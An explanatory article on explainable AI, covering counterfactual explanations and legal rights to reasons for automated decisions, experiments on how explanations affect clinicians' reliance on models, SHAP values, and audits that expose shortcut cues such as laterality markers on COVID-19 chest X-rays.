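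To make his complaint, Behm would have needed to know the counterfactual, that a better personality score would have won him an interview, but he also had to connect the low score to his illness and show that the illness did not affect his work. He could point to jobs in which he had received no negative feedback about his behaviour. Another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might have no such record.

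A model can also use a reasonable pattern that doesn't fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that rates a man called Yaojun as at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have done so if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so diet is a sensible input. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in their example leaves him with too much iron. The counterfactual lets him argue that the model is probably wrong about him, if he knows enough medicine to make the connection.

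This method is poorly suited to finding mistakes in the data, as the loan example suggests. An applicant who learns what debt-to-income ratio she needed can compare it with her own and discover that the bank has the wrong figure. But if the explanation mentions something else, she won't learn of the mistake. It is much simpler for the bank to show applicants the data it holds, ask them to confirm it, and rerun the model after any correction.

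Checking one person's data cannot reveal that a model has the wrong target. Huang and Grote mention the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs. A patient could find every entry in her file correct and receive an accurate explanation of what would have changed her score, even though the score measured spending instead of illness. The fault is in the model's justification, so the people who build and audit the model have to find it.

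A decision-maker can also choose which counterfactual to disclose, because many are true of the same decision. A company has an interest in telling a rejected applicant that an internship would have changed the result, and not that being of a different race would have. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, whom Huang and Grote cite, call this selective disclosure "explanation hacking". They would require the explanation that best helps the person understand the reasons for the decision. Huang and Grote think this requirement is still too narrow, because race may have changed the result without being the main reason for it.

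### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to query the model several times with changes of their own choosing. Behm could have asked how changing his personality score, and then his race, would affect the decision, instead of only being told that a PhD would have got him the job. People also know things about their own lives that the institution does not.

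In the loan example, the applicant's best first query is to enter her own correct details. If she enters $50,000 and no missed payments and the model approves her, she knows that the lender's file must differ from the facts. This works only if she fills in the whole form herself. If the form is already filled in from the lender's file and she has to choose which entry to change, she must first suspect the entry that is wrong.

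Unlimited queries could also let a competitor copy the model. Someone who knows that the income threshold lies between $0 and $128,000 can find it to the nearest $1,000 with seven yes-or-no answers, by halving the range each time. Seven more answers would give the threshold for people with one missed payment. If the two thresholds are $40,000 and $55,000, the lender treats a missed payment like $15,000 of lost income. With some models, an outsider might also infer sensitive facts about other people. Privacy protections exist, but they require a limit on the number of queries.

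A limit on questions makes it more important to choose them well. People could start with their most plausible suspicion, or spread their questions over different kinds of input. Huang and Grote suggest extending model cards, the short documents that describe a model's performance, to list the inputs that matter most on average. Like Vredenburgh, they also want caseworkers who know the field and the law. Such a caseworker might have told Behm to ask about the personality test.

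All this costs money, and it may help well-off applicants most because they can more easily change their circumstances to suit the model. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable, but they conclude that counterfactual explanations are not a cheap solution on their own.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15 lets people obtain the data an organisation holds about them and, for the automated decisions covered by Article 22, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dirutigliano and Baldini contrast this phrase with the explicit right to explanation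 in the EU's later AI Act.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether that phrase gave people a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice addressed the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation, might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

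The right to see her data may help the loan applicant more than an explanation of the model's logic. She would see the missed payment directly, and Article 16 entitles her to have it corrected if it is wrong.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary accepts a method that compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Suppose those people have an average income of $45,000 and an average of 0.2 missed payments. They get 9 points for income and lose 0.6 for missed payments, while the refused applicant gets 10 points for income and loses 3 for a missed payment. Her income is higher than theirs, so the notice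 would name the missed payment, although the nearest counterfactual pointed to her income.

If the information came from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets her dispute mistakes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 and 2023 circulars that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for adverse decisions. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender would need to check whether a given circular still applies. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B and does not depend on the circulars.

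The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) summarise them in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. Articles 13 and 14 require the provider to supply information on the system's capabilities, its limits and how to interpret its outputs, and to make human oversight possible. These duties mainly serve the organisation using the system. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask that organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also applies when the system only supports a human decision, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off each refusal.

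*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14. The new date is 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement, so a lender should check the amended text before assuming that Article 86 is postponed too.

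None of these laws names an explanation method. To assess which methods suit the AI Act, Sovrano and colleagues rated ten of them from 1 to 5 on seven properties. For Article 86, they looked for explanations of single decisions that are faithful, robust and short. They averaged each method's ratings separately for the properties related to faithfulness, robustness and brevity, giving less weight to properties that the Act only partly requires. They then averaged the three results.

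SHAP came first with 0.80. It is a feature-attribution method that divides the difference between one output and an average output among the inputs. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, gets 0.8 for faithfulness, 0.4 for robustness and 0.8 for brevity under the same formula. Its average is 0.67, the same as the method listed third. Its robustness score is the lowest of the three because repeated runs can produce different counterfactuals for the same person.

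The researchers based these scores on their own judgment, revising first estimates from ChatGPT. They did not test the explanations on people who had been refused anything, and they warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The ranking held when they varied the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings.

The loan applicant would also learn different things from the two leading kinds of explanation. If SHAP compared her with people who only just passed, it would add 1 point for her income and subtract 2.4 points for the missed payment. That would lead her to the error in her file, but if the record had been correct, she would not have learned how much more she needed to earn.

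## Explanations for people who act on a model's output

A doctor, fraud analyst or factory inspector who works with a model must decide, often many times a day, whether to follow its output or overrule it. They use an explanation while making that decision, unlike a refused loan applicant, who reads one afterwards. The explanation helps them if it makes right outputs easier to tell from wrong ones.

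### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* means following an output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting one that is right. Suppose four doctors see the same 100 patients, using a model that outputs yes or no for a diagnosis and is correct for 80 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, a doctor who rejects a wrong output gets the diagnosis right.

| Doctor | Right outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
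|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 2 | 80 | 96 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 60 | 80 |

Doctors A and B follow the model equally often, but A gets 28 more patients right. A measure of average trust would not distinguish them. B accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, four-fifths. Doctors C and D are equally accurate but have opposite faults, so the advice that each needs is the reverse of the other's.

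Accuracy can mislead as well. If the model is right in a share p of cases, and a doctor follows a share a of its right outputs and a share w of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

Suppose an explanation is merely persuasive and raises both a and w by d. Accuracy then changes by (2p − 1) × d, which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. If the model is right 80% of the time, making the doctor 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong, adds 6 percentage points of accuracy, even though she is no better at recognising its mistakes.

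Experiments therefore need to include wrong outputs and report a and w separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree more with the model makes them more accurate.

### What each kind of explanation lets a person check

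| Shown to the user | What the user can check | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map over an image | Whether the model responded to a plausible place | What it responded to in that place |
| Feature attributions | Whether the named values are correct, recent and medically relevant | Whether the numbers describe the model faithfully |
| Similar past cases | Whether this patient resembles them, and what happened to them | Which similarities mattered, and whether treatment explains the outcomes |
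| Confidence estimate | Which outputs deserve a second look | Why the model is unsure, and where it is confidently wrong |
| A simple model's own terms | How much each input added or subtracted | Whether the pattern reflects cause and effect |

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Suppose a model reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray and the map colours the lower left lung. The model may have responded to a cloudy patch, the edge of the heart, a tube, or a grainy texture typical of one hospital's scanner. If these overlap, the map can look the same whichever one the model used. A radiologist who sees a cloudy patch there may assume that the model used it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has written that such maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking" (quoted in Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025, *In defence of post-hoc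 explanations in medical AI*). Colour in an absurd place, such as the label in the corner of the film, is still a good reason to distrust the output.

A doctor can do more with an explanation that names a laboratory value. If a model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the explanation lists high blood lactate, she can check that the sample is recent and came from this patient. She knows that high lactate should raise the risk, and she may also know that the patient had a seizure an hour ago, which can raise lactate without any infection. This information helps her judge the warning only if the explanation accurately reflects how the model used the lactate value.

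A clinician can use confidence estimates to decide which outputs need the most attention. The estimates need to be calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the outputs marked "90% confident" are right. Estimates calibrated on past patients may not be calibrated for patients of an unfamiliar kind.

### The earlier experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked online participants to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The models made practically the same predictions but used either two inputs or eight, and only some participants could see the weights. People who saw a two-input model with its weights were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. People who could see the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information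 to take in. The weights were perfectly faithful, so faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful to the person making the decision.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well, such as judging the tone of reviews, so that each could catch the other's mistakes. Advice from the model improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

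In a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. Without help, they were 73.0% accurate. They then saw outputs from an ordinary model and from models deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in very old patients. About half also saw image-based explanations. The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

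| Model | Output only | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even 7.2 points is well short of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour, the study's first author, called for tools that explain a model's decisions in a way clinicians can understand.

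### Heat maps on circuit boards and chest X-rays

Two experiments with experienced professionals, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), had more encouraging results. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one. Everyone saw the model's score, from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 meant a suspected defect or lesion. A randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heat map.

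| Average result (%) | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Right outputs followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards (or X-rays with lesions) that people identified and the share of sound boards (or clear X-rays) that they passed.

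With heat maps, the factory workers followed more correct outputs and overruled more wrong ones, without taking longer. The radiologists also followed more correct outputs, but they overruled fewer wrong ones. They still did better overall because the model was wrong about only 5 of the 50 X-rays, judging by its accuracy figures. On average, a radiologist with heat maps followed about four more of the 45 correct outputs and about 0.3 more of the 5 wrong ones. Five images are too few to establish that the maps caused over-reliance, but there is no sign that they helped radiologists catch the model's errors.

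The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heat maps, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. That is a benefit because a false alarm can send a healthy person for a CT scan.

The difference between the two experiments may come from what people could verify. The factory's maps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, and a worker could look there and see whether a component was missing. A faint shadow on an X-ray is much harder to verify by looking again. Senoner and colleagues did not test this explanation, but another of their results fits it. When people recruited online with no factory experience did the circuit-board task, heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the workers.

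### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain its output in words, which a doctor can compare with medical knowledge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several formats on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist typed free-text diagnoses for 20 real cases from a medical journal's image quiz. A control group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

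Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group. The single diagnosis and the list raised it by 5.0 and 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. The format also affected how accurate GPT-4's own answers were. Its diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the single diagnosis, while the first diagnosis on its list was right in only 65%. Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may therefore have come from more accurate diagnoses.

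Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that accounted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. They also looked separately at cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without help. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage there, but this comparison leaves out the cases in which the formats differed most, so it doesn't show that the format is unimportant.

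Radiologists followed GPT-4 about as often when its explanation was wrong as when it was correct, which suggests they were not checking the reasoning. When GPT-4 listed several diagnoses and the first was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and 80% if it was not, compared with 25% to 31% for wrong diagnoses in the other two formats. GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in different formats, so the gap may partly reflect how plausible those mistakes were. Still, listing alternatives did not obviously protect radiologists against a wrong first choice.

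### What the reviews of 2025 and 2026 change

Results from single experiments vary with the task, the people and the quality of the advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI) in classification tasks. People who received advice with explanations did better than people who received no advice. In a comparison covering 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning weaker safeguards against misleading results, tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

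*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and suggests that the type of explanation matters. Attribution methods, which include most heat maps, often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Several studies linked better decisions to explanations that showed similar past cases or used named medical concepts, such as the irregular border of a mole. Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence methodologically fragile, so it is a reason to test such explanations further but a weak basis for preferring them.

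The choice of comparison also affects how successful human use of AI appears. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), 76 of the 87 studies that compared people working with AI against people working alone reported positive results. A harder test is whether the person and the model together outperform whichever of them is better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of 74 studies found that, on average, they do not.

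*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed those 74 studies and argued that most gave people no chance to learn when to trust the model. The typical participant saw about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the studies included conditions with such feedback.

Berger and colleagues compared the joint performance of a person and a model with that of the better of the two alone, in units of roughly one standard deviation. A negative difference means the pair did worse. When people saw explanations but received no feedback, the estimated difference was −0.31, with a 95% credible interval from −0.48 to −0.11. With both explanations and feedback, it was +0.3, but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, included zero. Among studies without explanations, they found no evidence that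 feedback made a difference.

The negative figure comes from a comparison with the better of the person and the model, not with unexplained advice, so it does not mean that explanations harmed performance. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern. Learning is still a plausible mechanism, because a radiologist who finds out which highlighted shadows were tumours can work out which highlights to trust. In ordinary practice, radiologists may find this out months later or never, so a hospital might have to provide the feedback by training them on past cases with known outcomes.

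### The dispute over explanations for clinicians

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that post-hoc explanations offer "ersatz understanding", because doctors may think they understand the model when the reasons given are not the ones it used. Changing a few pixels may also change the explanation greatly. They want regulators to focus on how a device performs when its intended users operate it, with well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Doctors already prescribe drugs without having studied the trials, because they trust the experts who have.

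They exempt models that are interpretable from the start, and prefer such models where fairness requires open rules, as in rationing dialysis machines.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, as Hatherley and colleagues summarise it, that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that the doctor should accept it. This applies even to faithful explanations, including the readable asthma rule in the pneumonia project.

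Hatherley and colleagues answer the critics in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. They point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and that scientists learn from simplified models they know to be false. An approximate explanation can likewise help a doctor predict how a model's output will change when a patient's data change, as Wang and Yin found in a 2021 experiment. It can also make the doctor and the model together more accurate.

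For that last claim they rely on Senoner and colleagues, but their summary needs two corrections. They describe the 4.7-point gain as an improvement over the model alone, but it was measured against radiologists who saw the model's score without a heat map. They also quote the finding that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule wrong outputs, which was true only of the factory workers, not the radiologists. The experiment still supports their more modest claim that an approximate explanation can improve joint accuracy.

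The two sides partly address different questions, and both could be right. Babic and colleagues oppose making explanations a condition of approval, while Hatherley and colleagues argue that explanations can be useful. The evidence supports the defenders of explanations when the model is usually right and users can check what the explanation points to, as the factory workers could. Feedback about outcomes may increase the benefit. The critics have a stronger case when a model has a systematic fault that users don't recognise from the explanation, as in the *JAMA* study, or when people accept reasons without checking them. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

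One suggestion is to make users think before they see the explanation, for example by having them record their own judgment first or wait 30 seconds. A radiologist reading routine scans might be able to wait, but a dispatcher handling a possible cardiac arrest could not.

A hospital can test whether explanations inform its own clinicians by running a trial that includes some outputs known to be wrong and compares decisions made with and without explanations. The trial can also include false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test in which researchers, without telling the doctors, randomly re-paired the patient's features with their supposed contributions to the recommended insulin dose. If clinicians follow the advice just as readily with scrambled explanations as with real ones, the content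 of the explanations is not helping them decide.

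## Testing which inputs a model relies on

A clinician who catches a wrong output protects one patient. Developers and auditors can look for the faulty input behind many wrong outputs, because they can run the model on thousands of cases and alter those cases as they like. The work has six steps:

1. List the inputs that should affect the output, the direction in which each should push it, and the inputs that should have no effect.
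2. Read the model if it is interpretable. If it isn't, use feature attribution to get a first idea of which inputs matter.
3. Compare groups of cases in which a suspected cue and the correct label disagree.
4. Run an intervention test: change the cue, hold the rest fixed, and record how the output changes.
5. Carry out external validation, on data from places or times that did not supply the training data.
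6. Repair the model or its data, then repeat the tests.

The list in step 1 has to come from people who know the field and how the data came about. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes how models for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays relied on chest drains. Doctors insert a drain after finding the collapsed lung, so the drain predicts the label well in old records but does not help with undiagnosed patients. A radiologist could have put drains on the list before anyone trained a model.

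Other cues match the label by chance, and no expert can foresee those. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate how likely this is. If an irrelevant yes-or-no feature is present in half of all cases, the probability that it takes the same value in all n positive cases is 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 16 for five cases and about 1 in 1,000 for eleven. A photograph has many such features, so with only a few positive cases some will match. Negative cases help expose them, because such a feature also appears in about half of those. They help less when the feature is rare among the negatives, as a copyright tag may be.

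### Dividing the credit among inputs

For an opaque model, step 2 often means computing SHAP values. They rest on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this output and the average output. Input i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

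where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output to expect when one knows only the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change that comes from learning input i as well. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that input i makes, over every order in which one could reveal the inputs. With the 46 findings in the pneumonia records there are about 70 trillion sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or takes advantage of the form of the model.

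The definition of v(S) does not specify how to handle inputs outside S, and that choice can greatly change the result. For example, suppose a model has two binary inputs, outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 1 half the time. For the input (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the two inputs is 0.5.

One standard version, usually called interventional, fills in an unknown input with values drawn at random from the data, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional version uses only values that occur together with the known inputs.

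| Known inputs | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The inputs can be added in two orders, x₁ first or x₂ first, and each order has a weight of one half. In the interventional version, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. In the conditional version, whichever input comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25, even though the model never uses x₂.

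Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional version measures input reliance, which is how the output would change if somebody changed the input. The conditional version measures how much an auditor could learn about the output by learning the input. Suppose a pneumonia model has inputs for both asthma and wheezing but uses only wheezing. The interventional version gives asthma no credit, which is what a developer needs to know before editing the model. The conditional version gives asthma some credit, from which a hospital can see that its asthmatic patients tend to get low risk estimates.

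Computing the interventional version requires running the model on combinations such as (1,0), which never occur in the data, and a complicated model may give strange outputs for them. Readers of a table of SHAP values need to know which version produced it before they can conclude that the model uses an input.

### Cases in which the cue misleads

A model that uses a shortcut and a model that uses the right evidence give the same answers on most cases in a dataset, but they differ on cases where the shortcut suggests the wrong answer. To test the collapsed-lung models, an auditor would collect X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain, and X-rays with a drain in which the lung has re-expanded. A model that misses many of the collapsed lungs in the first group and wrongly reports collapsed lungs in the second is probably responding to the drain.

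*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) turns this comparison into an automatic screening test for text classifiers. Its main task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the training data, and a quick way to write a contradiction is to add "not" or "never". In the data, the odds that the right answer is "contradiction" are 2.86 times higher when the hypothesis contains a negation word, so a model could score well by counting negations.

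Ravuru and Srivastava look for such cues without knowing them in advance. They have a language model read training examples, with the labels removed, and suggest surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. It produced 625 suggestions from 5,000 examples. Their program removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172. It then tested whether each pattern was correlated with a label, repeated the test on held-out examples, and kept ten.

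A link between a cue and a label in the data does not mean that the model uses it. The screening test therefore looks only at texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. Suppose 200 texts contain a negation word although "contradiction" is the wrong answer, and the model gives that answer for 60 of them. Suppose also that "contradiction" is wrong for another 1,000 texts, which have no negation word, and that the model gives it for 100. The rates are 30% and 10%, and 160/1,200 or 13.3% for both groups together. The two-proportion z-test divides the difference by its standard error:

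z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √[0.133 × 0.867 × (1/200 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 0.20 / 0.0263 ≈ 7.6.

Any value above about 1.64 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a serious explanation. The comparison works only because real contradictions are excluded from both groups. If they were left in the second group, a good model would answer "contradiction" for them, the 10% would rise, and the comparison could fail to show the reliance on negation.

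Even with a z of 7.6, the model may be responding to something other than the negation. Sentences with a negation may tend to be longer, or closer to a real contradiction.

### Removing the cue

The next stage of UNMASK removes the cue without changing the correct label. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites the text with as few changes as possible. For example, it might change "The shop does not open before dawn" to "The shop stays closed until dawn". The program reruns its line of code to check that the cue is gone, and a second language model judges whether the correct label has stayed the same. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with comments on what went wrong.

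For each pair of texts the program records

Δp = p(cue's label, edited text) − p(cue's label, original text).

It counts the model as using the cue if the average is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two fairly small language models from 2018 and 2019 with known weaknesses on this task. All ten cues passed the screening test on both models. The edits confirmed nine for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, so an auditor who stopped after screening would have concluded that RoBERTa relied on four shortcuts that the stricter test did not confirm. Five of the ten cues illustrate the range of results.

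| Cue | Label it goes with | Odds ratio in the data | Average Δp, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
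| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The cue in the last row has the strongest link with its label, and the paper takes its failure as a sign that a model may not use a cue even when it is strongly linked to a label in the data. That is true in general, but this row is weak evidence for it. The cue's average shift of −7.4 points is nearly as large as the one for negation words, so it apparently failed because the shift was not statistically significant. The cue occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which may have left too few texts to edit. RoBERTa's results for the three cues that only BERT used are more convincing, because the shifts were under 3 points and the confidence intervals included zero.

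Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the test on film reviews, where it should find nothing, because words like "superb" and "worst" go together with the verdict by expressing it. The edits confirmed none of the 13 lists of such words that they could test on two sets of reviews, and the average shifts were under 1 point. An edit that keeps a review negative presumably replaces one negative word with another, so the result means that BERT didn't depend on particular words.

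Results on a third task, flagging toxic comments, show why step 1 comes first. The edits confirmed all ten cues for the models tested. Removing racial or ethnic identifiers lowered BERT's estimate that a comment was toxic by 48.5 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 66.8. The test measures both effects on the same scale, so a person has to decide that an insult is a sensible input for this purpose and the name of an ethnic group is not.

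These effect sizes are upper limits. When a comment contained several cues, the edit removed them all at once. When the researchers removed one cue at a time, one of the ten (exclamations) no longer passed on BERT. An edit may also change something besides the cue. In an audit of 100 accepted edits to the sentence pairs, six had altered the correct answer, and in those cases the model was right to change its output. UNMASK also cannot find a shortcut that nobody can write as a line of code, such as a topic or style.

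Changing the real object, where possible, avoids some of these doubts. DeGrave mentions a study in which researchers compared a commercial skin-cancer system's outputs for skin before and after marking it with purple surgical ink, and found that the system relied partly on the ink.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models and tested them using most of the steps above. They assembled two datasets.

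| Dataset | Source | COVID-19 | X-rays | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One American research hospital | Negative | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| I | Figures in scientific papers, and websites | Positive | 408 | 262 |
| II | One hospital in Valencia, Spain | Negative | 96,270 | 63,939 |
| II | Several hospitals in the same region | Positive | 1,596 | 1,015 |

Dataset I was assembled in the same way as the data for the well-known models. All its positive images came from one collection and all its negative images from another, so anything that consistently differed between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Dataset II's positives and negatives also came from separate collections, made at different times. It was meant to be a fairer case because all its images came from one region and one research team had published them.

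The researchers trained models on each dataset and tested them on new images from the same dataset and on images from the other. According to DeGrave's thesis, which includes a later version of the study, the AUC fell from 0.992 in the first test to 0.76 in the second for one training set, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing in one case and three-fifths in the other. Nine other architectures, including some that other groups had built for COVID-19, also did much worse on images from the other dataset, so the fall was not specific to one design.

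Images in scientific papers probably show obvious disease, while the Spanish positives came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. A model that had learned the true signs of COVID-19 could still have missed them. To rule out this explanation for the gap, the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained.

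They then used attribution to look for the cues. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an image with many COVID-negative images and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel as one image is gradually changed into the other. Some of the heat maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the laterality marker (the letter on an X-ray that tells left from right), the edges of the image or the diaphragm. They also trained a pair of networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, and vice versa. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the markers and borders too.

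The researchers then edited images to see how the model's output changed. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, the model's log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million. Any crude edit might change a neural network's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison. None of these lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. In another test, they moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images. This raised the log-odds by 6.57, more than nearly all the random patches did.

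The figures for the markers come from a single pair of images, so they show that a marker can outweigh everything else in an image, but not how many patients this affected. The external results suggest that shortcuts of some kind affected a great many patients. Shortcuts may also explain some of the accuracy that remained at the new hospitals, because patients' positions differed in a similar way in both datasets, and external validation cannot expose a shortcut that also holds at the new site.

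The researchers first suspected a problem when external performance dropped, then used heat maps to identify possible causes and swaps to test them. DeGrave notes that groups that had developed COVID-19 models published only one to three heat maps each, too few to notice that markers were repeatedly highlighted.

### Repair

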